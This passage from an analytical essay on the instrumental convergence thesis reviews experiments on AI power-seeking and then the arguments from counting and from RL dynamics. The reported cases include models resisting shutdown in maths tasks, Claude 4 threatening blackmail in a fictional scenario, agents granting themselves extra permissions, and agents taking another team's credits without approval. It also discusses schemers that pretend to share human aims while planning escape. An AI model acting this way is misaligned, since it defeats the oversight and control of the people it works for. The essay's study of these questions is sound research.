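If the assistant draws credits in 60% of the translation trials where they would help and 5% of those where they wouldn't, $D$ for translation is 55 percentage points. That result alone would show only that the assistant takes means to one end. If the pursuit claim is true, $D$ should be well above zero for most of the goals, and the assistant should hardly ever draw credits it can't use.

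Swapping goals in this way is practical. *EVOKE* (2026), which describes a method for training language-model agents, changes only the goal and keeps the situation, history and available actions fixed. For example, at an online checkout, an agent should place the order if its goal is to buy now, but return to the cart if its goal is to revise its selection. An experimenter could likewise keep an offer of extra credits fixed and change only the agent's goal.

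The test has to exclude at least four rival explanations:

- **Imitation of human text.** Models learn from writing in which people, and fictional robots, cling to life and money. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports training models on answers that defend their own continued operation. The trained models went on to argue against shutdown in a separate set of 36 interactive scenarios. This shows that text can produce the behaviour, though not that it does so in ordinary models. If imitation is the cause, pursuit should depend on how closely a scene resembles a familiar story, and not on whether the resource helps.
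- **Ambiguous instructions.** The model may think that its user wants the job finished at any cost. In that case, pursuit should disappear once the instructions are clear, even if the resource is still useful.
- **Role-play.** The model may treat the scenario as a puzzle or a drama and act the part it seems to call for. Pursuit should then increase with dramatic cues, or when the model suspects a test.
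- **Direct reward for acquisition.** Training may have rewarded a model for collecting things or getting past obstacles until this became a habit. The model would then keep doing it when it was no use.

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has suggested that resistance to shutdown could come partly from reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues more generally that training can give models a non-instrumental tendency to seek power. Such a model might carry out dangerous steps of a plan that had no chance of succeeding. That would be a good reason to worry about the model, but it would not support the instrumental convergence thesis, because the power would not be useful to the model.

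The UK AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, also notes that researchers usually find worrying behaviour by searching for it, so their results don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

### What models write about shutdown and power

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, introduced the InstrumentalEval benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The benchmark has 76 written scenarios on topics such as shutdown, self-copying, avoiding monitoring and deceiving people. The model being tested answers each one, and a second model judges whether the answer contains the kind of reasoning the thesis predicts.

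Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used this benchmark to follow one model through its training, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers had released copies from many stages. The model was trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The judge found instrumental reasoning in 25.0% of answers (19 of 76 scenarios) after the first stage and 38.2% after the second. The rate peaked at 46.1% (35 scenarios) early in the reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% (9 scenarios) in the finished model.

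The evidence for the final fall is stronger than the evidence for the peak. A second judge model agreed with the first on 88% of the finished model's answers but only 55% of those at the peak, which is little better than chance. In a preliminary test on a larger version of OLMo-3, the rate also fell, from 35.5% after the examples to 22.4% in the finished model.

This experiment tests a pursuit claim about one family of models, and only through what the models write. Alparslan and colleagues counted the fall as evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily strengthens instrumental behaviour. But they suggest that reinforcement learning based on checking answers to set problems may narrow a model's behaviour without creating the open-ended pressure that other kinds might create. Someone who expects long, open-ended tasks to produce power-seeking can therefore accept the result.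 The experiment also has no versions of its scenarios in which survival or resources would be useless, so we can't tell from a high or low rate whether usefulness was the reason.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, showed how much the rate of instrumental behaviour depends on the prompt. He added one of two short passages to the scenarios. One encouraged the model to prioritise completing its objective without interruption and to preserve its ability to act, and the other required it to be open and obey people's orders to stop. The judge found instrumental behaviour in 81.7% of answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B Instruct with the first passage and 2.8% with the second. For the version not trained to follow instructions, the figures were 60.0% and 25.4%.

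The passage that raised the rate is close to a request for the behaviour, so 81.7% is mainly evidence that the model follows instructions. The low figure is more informative, because one paragraph was enough to suppress the behaviour in these scenarios. Part of the drop came from the model refusing to answer, which it did in 19.7% of cases. Hoscilowicz also found that larger models had slightly lower rates than smaller ones when told to comply, but for the Instruct models the rates were 2.8% and 4.2%, a difference of about one scenario. He warns against reading anything into differences of a few points.

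He wanted to measure how far people can steer a model, so neither result would have counted for or against the thesis. But the experiment rules out one simple pursuit claim, that models like these will produce such plans regardless of their instructions.

### The shutdown experiments

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested what models do when shutdown would interrupt a task. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message saying that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. If a model still managed to answer later problems, they counted this as resistance.

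Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that three of the most capable models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction had priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%.

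Thorstad thinks the problem lies largely with Grok 4 and that the results for the other twelve models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs in which the user asked the models to comply, but without that request, two other models resisted about as often as Grok 4. His stronger objection is that this was a single task in which nobody could come to significant harm, so it can't show what a model would do when the stakes were catastrophic.

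In July 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind rebuilt the experiment to find out why the models resisted. They used a stricter standard, on which anything other than asking for the next problem immediately counted as a failure to comply. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition:

| Condition | Would staying on help with the maths task? | Runs in which the model complied at once |
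|---|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | Yes | 7% |
| The user says in advance that the model must allow a shutdown | Yes | 84% |
| The user adds that shutdown has priority over the task | Yes | 100% |
| The user also says that a newer model will replace this one | Yes | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | No | 100% |

The two versions with clear priorities also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini. (Zero failures in 1,000 runs still leaves room for a small rate. If a model really resisted three times in a thousand, it would get through 1,000 runs without doing so about 5% of the time.)

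The researchers concluded that the models were unsure which of two instructions mattered more, and that the experiment gave little evidence of a drive to survive. Role-play probably contributed too. When the model failed to comply in runs without an advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning 33% of the time that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. With the warning, there were fewer failures, but the model wrote this in 89% of them. One of the researchers compared the setting to an escape room, where an announcement that the game will end early sounds like part of the game.

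These results are strong evidence against survival as an important final goal for these models, since a model that valued its own existence should have resisted replacement. They are much weaker evidence against survival as an instrumental goal. The first and last rows of the table have the same instructions but differ in whether staying on helps with the task, and resistance disappeared when it didn't help. An instrumental explanation predicts this result, since a robot that has already delivered its coffee no longer needs to stay on. Ambiguity in the instructions would also explain it, because the instructions no longer conflict when staying on is useless.

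The two explanations are compatible. Ambiguous instructions can explain why a model took finishing the problems as its goal, and instrumental reasoning can explain why that goal led it to resist shutdown. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post preferred to say that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help, but cares more about following explicit instructions. Another replied that a model that protects its current task is importantly different from one that has learned to preserve itself in general. Only the second would have a goal that a sentence in the prompt couldn't override.

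The first commenter wrote that it would be extremely surprising if AI systems didn't pursue instrumental subgoals, because otherwise they would do badly on nearly every long task. But the commenter didn't find it surprising that clear instructions could remove one such behaviour from the models of 2025. So the commenter would have counted a complete lack of resistance in the original setting against the pursuit claim, but not a lack of resistance after the instructions were clarified. The commenter also predicted that instrumental reasoning would grow stronger with more training on long tasks, which researchers could check on later models if they measured it the same way each time.

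In a better-known experiment from 2025, Anthropic's model Claude 4 received fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* notes that Anthropic had not observed such blackmail in real use. A single dramatic scenario like this can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not whether it acted from an instrumental motive or was imitating or role-playing, because a reader of thrillers would also expect blackmail to come next.

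### Extra permissions and extra resources

More recent tests have models work on simulated computers, and some of these tests let the models acquire resources. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models carry out 2,800 system administration tasks. The models could complete each task without gaining extra power, but gaining it would have given them some advantage. For instance, a model that had to create an account for an auditor could also grant itself wider permissions.

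A judge model flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. After correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's figure probably overstates its power-seeking, since Azarm and colleagues attribute some of it to the model hallucinating assignments. The average score for acquiring resources was 0.87% before correction. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues also explicitly told one model to seek power, and the judge flagged every run.

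Models sought power in 1% of tasks when the prompt warned that a pass rate below 70% would lead to termination, compared with 2% without the warning. With 700 tasks in each condition, that is about 7 cases against 14, too few to show that threats reduce power-seeking. But if models had a strong wish to survive, the threat should have made them seek more power. Power-seeking varied more clearly with difficulty. It occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of tasks that took five or fewer. This could be because extra power is more useful when the ordinary route is hard, although long tasks also give a model more opportunities to do something odd.

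SysAdmin tests the pursuit claim in a setting where models have little to gain from extra permissions. If a model can finish its work without them, it may well leave them alone even if it is instrumentally rational. The low rates are good news about these models in this setting, but they don't show what the models would do if they needed the permissions. Azarm and colleagues add that tasks of up to 25 turns may be too short for instrumental convergence to emerge, so they probably wouldn't have counted even a rate of zero against the thesis in general.

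*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the test that comes closest to separating usefulness from other causes. Ten models were given seven office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or submitting a job to a computing cluster by a deadline. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In the budget task, the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each model attempted eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs across all models. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

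The study reports the first and last counts in this table directly, and the others follow from the differences it gives:

| Version of the tasks | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden and useful, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| The same as the first row, but the prompt calls success critical | 4 |
| Permitted and useful, official procedure works | 17 |
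| Permitted but useless, official procedure works | 1 |
| Forbidden and useful, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The fourth and fifth rows matter most for the thesis. Permission is the same in both, but the models took the shortcut in 8.1% of runs when it was useful and in 0.5% when it wasn't, so $D$ is about 7.6 percentage points on average. This comparison is a real test because equal rates would have been evidence against an instrumental explanation of what these models did.

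In the other rows, vague rules more than tripled the number of cases, so ambiguity matters, but it can't explain the difference between the two permitted versions. Raising the stakes had no effect, though one would expect it to if the model were playing a part in a drama. Only 11 transcripts showed clear signs that the model suspected a test, and in ten of those it didn't take the shortcut. A review of the 86 cases confirmed 83 as shortcuts aimed at the task, and in 74 of these the model had tried the official procedure first.

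The experiment also provides some evidence that the credits' usefulness depended on whether the official procedure worked. When it did, models completed 98.9% of the tasks, nearly always by that procedure, so the shortcut could hardly have raised their success rate, even where it saved effort. When the procedure was blocked, completion fell to 12%, and the credits were close to indispensable for success.

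Each of the experiment's seven tasks has its own goal and its own shortcut, so the experiment doesn't offer one resource to agents with many different goals. Three tasks account for 85% of the cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that their results don't by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. The results show that usefulness affects what some models do, but a convergence claim also requires showing that it does so for most goals.

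Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. In a follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. They took it in 4 of 18 when the prompt included a reminder of the policy, and also in 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. The samples are small, but the reporting option is an interesting remedy because it gives the model a better alternative without making the resource less useful.

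*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) varied the supply of resources in a simulated world where agents running on an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had to survive. As the supply fell from high to medium to low, the basic agent's score on a "greed index" rose from 1.14 to 1.76 and then 1.90. The agent seemed to pursue resources more as they became more useful, since an extra unit is more useful to an agent that is short of them. But a more elaborate version of the agent, with memory, scored 1.38, 1.24 and 1.34, with no such trend. And because every agent had to survive, the experiment can't show whether agents with other goals would behave the same way.

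*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) gave its agents no explicit goal of surviving. They still explored and gathered energy, and they made longer moves than random agents did. The experiment shows that models will collect a resource without being told to survive, but it doesn't show that they collect it as a means to something else. A model trained on text about many games might gather energy just because players usually do.

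### Protecting a model when no task requires it

Some models have protected an AI system when it is hard to see how this would help with their task. According to Fortune (2026), researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models would act to prevent other models from being shut down, although the prompts didn't stress completing any goal. A second Fortune (2026) article, published two days later, says the researchers suggested that the models were following patterns in human data, since people often protect those they care about. The researchers also considered a general aversion to harming other agents as an explanation.

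If either suggestion is right, some resistance to shutdown has nothing to do with instrumental reasoning. That makes every shutdown experiment harder to interpret, because a model might protect itself for those reasons instead. In a Google DeepMind team's tests of self-preservation, by contrast, scheming and sabotage fell to almost nothing when the prompts left out language emphasising the goal. This fits an instrumental explanation, because a model that cares less about the goal has less reason to protect itself. It would also fit a model that was simply following the prompt's emphasis.

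*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses role reversal to isolate the effect of a model's own position. The model advises whether to replace a deployed system with a new candidate, once in the role of the deployed system and once in the role of the candidate. The facts are the same both times, so general caution about switching should lead to the same advice. Models sometimes recommended keeping the deployed system when that was their role, but replacing it when they were the candidate. The bias was greatest when the candidate was less than 2% better. Consistent advice would have counted against a self-preservation bias. But the reversals don't show whether the bias is instrumental, because telling a model which system it is also gives it a role to act out.

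### What a null result should count for

Defenders of the thesis often have good reasons to discount an experiment that finds nothing. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties such as self-preservation, deception and self-replication. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not an estimate of probability. No study scored highly for resemblance to real use. They add that their review doesn't disconfirm the theoretical arguments from instrumental convergence, because the tests have gaps and the behaviour may emerge only in more capable systems.

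The point about gaps is sound, but it applies to positive results too. Suppose a test detects power-seeking in 60% of models that have the tendency and wrongly reports it in 10% of models that don't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a model has the tendency by 0.6/0.1, which is 6. A null result multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Anyone who says the test would probably have missed the tendency is lowering the 60% figure. If it drops to 10%, neither result changes the odds.

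Uuk and colleagues largely respect this symmetry. They classified one property, situational awareness, as "weakly implausible" on the evidence, and they note that studies with striking positive findings were probably more likely to enter their sample. Their expectation about more capable systems is reasonable, and their review covers systems only up to the middle of 2025. But this expectation is harder to test, because evidence can count against it only if someone specifies which abilities should be enough, and in what kind of task.

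OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorized to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so in none. This counts against the claim that more capable models will always overstep more. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

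### Why a refusal doesn't refute usefulness

In one run of the budget task, the official measures left the team 500 credits short. GLM-5.1, a model from Z.ai, took the credits from another team and completed the task. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall, wrote that finance would have to approve a transfer, and left the task unfinished.

GPT-5.5's refusal is evidence against the pursuit claim that it tends to take whatever its task requires, at least for tasks like this one. If it refused in enough tasks of enough kinds, we could reject that claim. But the refusal doesn't show that the credits were useless. They would have helped GPT-5.5 as much as they helped GLM-5.1, and the unfinished task is evidence of how much they mattered. To refute the usefulness claim, we would have to give a model the credits for free and find that they made no difference to most of its goals.

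One could object, as with Thorstad and the bank robbery, that GPT-5.5's real goal was to finish the task by approved means, for which the stolen credits were useless. But credits approved by finance would have served that goal very well, so the objection doesn't show that credits are useless for most goals.

A defender of the pursuit claim could also restrict it to agents that prioritize their task over their instructions. GPT-5.5's refusal would then no longer be a counterexample, but the claim would apply to fewer systems, and its importance would depend on how many such agents developers build.

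## What a near-certain premise can support

GPT-5.5 left the other team's credits alone, though they would clearly have been useful to it. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that money or computing power would help with most goals in ordinary environments. If everybody already accepts this, it is hard to see how citing it could change anyone's mind about whether AI is dangerous.

### How far an accepted claim can move anyone

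Let $T$ be the weak thesis and $H$ the hypothesis that advanced AI will seek power to a degree that endangers people. The chance that both are true can't be larger than the chance that $H$ is true, so

$$P(H \mid T) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } T)}{P(T)} \le \frac{P(H)}{P(T)}.$$

Suppose someone gives $H$ a probability of 10% and $T$ a probability of 98%. Becoming certain of $T$ can raise her probability for $H$ to at most 0.10/0.98, or about 10.2%. It gets that high only if she thinks $H$ can't be true without $T$. It could also fall to about 8.2% if she thinks $H$ is certain to be true when $T$ is false.

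The limit depends on how likely a person already thinks $T$ is. Somebody who gives $T$ only a 50% chance could go from 10% to 20% confidence in a conclusion on learning that $T$ is true. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cited people who found the idea of convergence preposterous, and an argument for the weak thesis could change those people's views a lot.

The bound doesn't show that $T$ is unimportant, because the 10% already includes whatever $T$ contributes. If she thinks $H$ requires $T$, learning that $T$ is false would lower her probability for $H$ from 10% to zero, while learning that $T$ is true would raise it by only 0.2 percentage points.

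Alibis work in the same way. If a film shows the defendant in Leeds at the time of a burglary in Bristol, her defence depends on the premise that nobody can be in both cities at once. Every juror already knows this, but without that premise the film would not clear her.

A deductive argument for $H$ might have these premises, with made-up probabilities:

- More resources would help with most possible goals (0.98).
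- The goals of the machines people build are typical in this respect (0.5).
- Getting the resources is worth the cost to those machines, and they act accordingly, to a dangerous degree (0.5).
- People fail to stop them (0.4).

If the four premises are independent, there is a 9.8% chance that all of them are true. Making the first one certain raises that to 10%, while making the second one certain raises it to 19.6%. A more rigorous proof of the first premise therefore barely strengthens the conclusion, though the argument still needs that premise even if a critic shows that it is trivial.

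### Learning something that was true all along

For an analytic claim, the bound seems to allow no change in probability at all. Bayesians usually require a rational person to give every logical truth a probability of 1, and learning something that already has a probability of 1 doesn't change the probability of anything else.

Garber argued in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that this requirement can't be right. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher Clark Glymour. In 1915, Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and the oddity clearly did support the theory. But astronomers had known about it for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1, and conditioning on it should have left Einstein's confidence in the theory unchanged.

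Garber argues that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered a logical relationship between his theory and Mercury's orbit. If he had built the theory to fit the orbit, finding that it fit would not have made him more confident. The puzzle arises only because the standard framework describes a reasoner who sees every logical consequence immediately. Garber finds it absurd to call ignorance of logic irrational while excusing ignorance of facts. He says that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

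He compares two ways of representing this kind of learning. One is to condition on the statement that the theory entails the evidence, as one would on any other discovery. But coherence seems to give that statement a probability of 1 from the start. The other is to let people be somewhat incoherent and repair their beliefs as they learn. But people can restore coherence in many ways, some of which raise confidence in the theory and some of which lower it. According to *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Garber's solution was to condition on the entailment. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, replies that approaches of this kind can't solve the problem of old evidence and that a classical Bayesian solution exists. Whoever is right about the formalism, people do change their minds when they notice that one claim follows from another.

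Russell's coffee robot is a good example. Let $L$ be the statement that wanting only to fetch coffee can give a robot a reason to disable its off switch. A reader who has always assumed that such a reason requires a built-in wish to survive might give $L$ a probability of 0.3. Suppose she gives $H$ a probability of 0.2 if $L$ is true and 0.02 if it is false. Her overall probability for $H$ is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074. When she works through the example and sees that $L$ is correct, her probability for $H$ rises to 0.2, although she has learned no new fact about robots.

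This can happen to her only once, so repeating the example to people who already understand it is no use. Logical learning can also reduce concern. Somebody who gives $H$ a 60% chance because he thinks usefulness entails pursuit should become less confident when he sees that it doesn't. Gallow and Thorstad offer that kind of correction, which is no more empirical than Russell's.

### Survival of the fittest

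Biologists have faced a similar complaint. If "the fittest" are whichever organisms survive and reproduce, then "survival of the fittest" means only that the survivors survive. The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, wrote in his 1970s autobiography that Darwinism was a valuable metaphysical research programme rather than a testable theory.

Popper withdrew this in a lecture published in 1978, "Natural Selection and the Emergence of Mind", saying that natural selection could be stated in a way that was far from tautological. He considered the most sweeping version, that every organ evolved because it was useful, testable but false, with the peacock's tail as a counterexample. The weak thesis has a similar choice of formulations, depending on how one defines power.

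Susan Mills and John Beatty offered a more systematic answer in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979). They treated fitness as a propensity, like salt's tendency to dissolve in water, which it has even when dry. An organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it can be expected to have in its environment, given its physical characteristics. In one of their cases, two identical twins are standing in a forest when lightning kills one. The other later has children. On the old definition the survivor was fitter, but on theirs the twins were equally fit and one was lucky. "The fitter organism left more offspring" can now be false, and when it is true, the difference in fitness can help explain why.

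Part of the theory is still mathematics. In "A Priori Causal Models of Natural Selection" (2011), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that claims about what *would* promote the spread of a trait can be a priori (knowable without observation), while claims about what *did* promote or cause it are empirical. He added that some of the a priori claims are far from obvious.

R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females is a good example. Suppose a generation of 40 males and 60 females has 120 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average three offspring and the females two. Parents with an inherited tendency to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency will spread until the sexes are balanced. This follows by arithmetic from Fisher's assumptions, such as that sons and daughters take the same resources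 to raise and that individuals mate across the whole population. In some wasps, brothers compete with each other to mate with their own sisters, and mothers produce far more daughters than sons. This doesn't refute the arithmetic, because these wasps don't meet the assumption about mating across the whole population.

So far, the comparison with the weak thesis holds. The power-seeking theorems are like Fisher's model, and the question of whether a warehouse robot meets their assumptions is like the question about wasps. Defining power as a propensity to achieve goals, like defining fitness as a propensity to reproduce, doesn't settle which physical things have that propensity. Biologists needed fieldwork to find out that dark wings help a moth survive in a wood blackened by soot, and finding out whether extra computing credits help an office assistant takes similar work.

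Biologists study populations that exist, so they can count the dark moths and the pale ones, whereas the weak thesis is about possible goals, most of which no agent has ever had. More importantly, natural selection has a mechanism that makes useful traits more common. Dark moths leave more offspring, which inherit the dark wings, so the trait spreads without any moth having to realise that it is useful. The weak thesis has no such mechanism, because an agent doesn't get computer chips just because they would help it. The agent would have to notice this and choose to act, or some process would have to favour agents that acquire chips. Training might be such a process, but it favours whatever earns reward, which may not be what would help an agent achieve its goals later.

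### From possible goals to trained ones

Many arguments for AI risk bridge this gap by counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes their general form. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. One such argument is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligent AI will probably have goals that are not.

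Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) attacked the version of the counting argument in a report by Joseph Carlsmith. That version concerns schemers, AIs that pretend to share our aims while planning to escape and gain power. The argument is that there seem to be many more ways to be a schemer than a non-schemer, because schemers could have a wide variety of final goals, while a non-schemer's motives have to be benign.

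The weak thesis supports the claim that schemers could have many different goals, because if behaving well in training and taking power later would serve almost any long-term goal, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. Belrose and Pope could accept this, because they object to treating the number of possible schemers as a guide to what training will produce.

They reply with a parallel argument about overfitting, which is when a network performs well on its training data by learning patterns that don't carry over to new data. Suppose a network has learned to label a set of photographs as cats or dogs, and we show it ten new ones. There are 1,024 ways to label the new photographs, all compatible with perfect performance on the old ones, and only one is completely correct. If we treated all 1,024 as equally likely, we would expect the network to do no better than chance. Trained networks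 usually do far better, so counting the possible labelings is a very poor way to predict how they perform.

This is a strong objection to treating all the possibilities as equally likely. Even some people who disagreed with much of the essay accepted that a uniform distribution over AI goals is a bad model, though they had several replies.

One objection is that the overfitting argument counts ways of labelling photographs, when it should count the possible internal settings of the network, which are what training adjusts. A huge number of settings may produce the same labels. If 90% of the settings that fit the old photographs also label the new ones correctly, then counting settings predicts success. On this view, counting can be a sound method if it is done over the settings that training searches. That seems right, though it makes the argument for scheming much harder to complete, since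 nobody knows what share of a large model's possible settings would make it a schemer.

Another reply is that networks generalise well partly because engineers spent years finding methods that prevent overfitting, and it would have been reasonable to worry about overfitting before then. The same approach would not obviously work for scheming, because engineers can detect overfitting by testing a network on photographs it hasn't seen, but a successful schemer behaves well whenever it thinks people are testing it.

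A more modest form of the argument is that if many kinds of schemer would do well in training, and we have no particular reason to think training avoids them, we should take seriously the possibility that it produces one. This version doesn't try to derive a probability from a ratio and is easier to defend, but it no longer supports a claim that catastrophe is the default. How seriously to take the possibility depends on what else we know about training.

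In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such arguments to a familiar creationist one. A chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 possible kinds at each place, can take about $10^{130}$ forms. Hardly any of them would do anything useful, so creationists conclude that proteins could not have arisen naturally. The count leaves out natural selection, which doesn't pick chains at random.

The comparison is an objection to treating a trained goal as a random draw, but it is less effective against counting only the goals that would earn high reward. Selection explains why a protein functions, but if two proteins function equally well, selection for that function doesn't explain why an organism has one and not the other. Similarly, reward can't directly distinguish between the training-compatible goals that Krakovna and Kramar counted. To know which one a model will end up with, we need to know more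 about how training works.

### Which traits spread in training

Some researchers are trying to replace counting with measurements of the training process. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form, it gives the change in the average level of a trait $z$ after one round of selection:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}},$$

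where $w$ is success and $\bar{w}$ is its average.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers mention its grader. Those answers are correct 70% of the time and the others 50%, for an average of 54%. If training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to its success, the share that mentions the grader rises to 0.14/0.54, or about 26%. The formula also gives a rise of about 6 percentage points, which is the covariance of 0.032 divided by 0.54.

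This equation is a mathematical identity, so no experiment could refute it, but researchers can still use it to decide what to measure. In the paper's first experiment, a simple simulated learner was rewarded only for the quality of its actions, and the trait was correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. A trait that no action displayed couldn't do either, however strongly it would have been correlated with reward.

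So a trait can "hitchhike", spreading without being useful. A useful trait can also fail to spread because the model never tries it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* likewise emphasises the model's starting point, and describes dynamics in which traits that start out common become more common. The weak thesis doesn't cover the starting point or these dynamics.

On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as a way to measure the training pressures that make some traits more common, and so test arguments that had been mostly qualitative. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across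 many environments, such as seeking reward.

To see why variety could matter, suppose a company can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they are all at one kind of puzzle, up to 10,000 attempts can reinforce a trick that works only on that puzzle. If the company spreads them evenly over 1,000 kinds, at most ten can reinforce each such trick. But all 10,000 can still reinforce a general habit, such as working out what the grader wants.

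*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, explored this idea with a toy model in which each answer comes from either reasoning about reward or a local skill. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over the local skill if it starts out performing better, or starts level and improves much faster. With many environments, it also benefits from whatever carries over between them. The post shows that a model that rarely reasons about reward at first can end up doing so most of the time if training is varied enough.

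That result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills do. According to the post, some of the result's other assumptions are unrealistic, such as that getting better at doing a task one way never helps with doing it the other way. A general habit also isn't necessarily dangerous, since arithmetic, as a commenter observed, probably generalises very well too.

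A real training run provides some evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in a run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that tracking the grader is a reliable way to get high reward under almost any reward function.

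This is a convergence claim, and its history illustrates how such claims can be useful. It is close to analytic that a capable model would score well by doing what its grader rewards. But the finding that o3 became more inclined to do what its grader rewards during training is empirical, and the experiment could have found otherwise.

This work largely supplies the information that the weak thesis lacks. It replaces an arbitrary measure over possible goals with the mix of tasks a developer actually uses, which somebody at the company can look up. It also supplies the mechanism missing from the comparison with natural selection. If gathering resources raises the reward on a large share of the training tasks, a habit of gathering them should spread. *Physics of RL* notes in a footnote that much of its discussion could apply to instrumental power-seeking if this condition holds.

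But whether the condition holds is an empirical question. In an office assistant's training, acquiring extra credits might help with 5% of the tasks and waste time on the rest. Training could then make the habit rarer, even if credits would be useful for most goals anyone could imagine. Developers can also train against the habit. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that reinforcement learning on long tasks does create pressure towards instrumental power-seeking, but that further training on good examples might remove the tendency.

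The prediction about reward-seeking doesn't carry over directly to scheming for other ends either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and involves no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A model that wants reward can skip most of the reasoning required of a model that wants paperclips, which has to work out that it should do well on this exam so that people will deploy it and it can make paperclips later. If the extra steps take effort or sometimes go wrong, training would tend to favour the model without them, however many possible goals could motivate a schemer.

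### What a harmless goal doesn't guarantee

The best case for the weak thesis is that it shows why a harmless goal doesn't guarantee a safe agent, which is a more modest claim than predicting catastrophe. A goal can be harmless in itself and still give an agent reason to take things people need or to stop them from intervening. A developer therefore can't infer that a robot is safe just because its only goal, fetching coffee, is harmless.

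Russell's example already shows that a harmless goal does not guarantee harmless means. But a developer could dismiss it as a curiosity and continue to treat dull goals as safe in general. The weak thesis is a reason not to, because it implies that the same resources are useful for most dull goals as well.

This argument doesn't depend on a precise measure over goals or on a claim about what training produces. It removes a reason for confidence but doesn't provide a reason for alarm. Suppose the developer is 99.9% sure that her robot is safe, and her only reason is that its goal is harmless. She should become less sure, but she can't work out from the thesis whether to settle at 99% or 60%. She would have to study what the robot can do, what it has learned and what would happen if it tried to get more resources.

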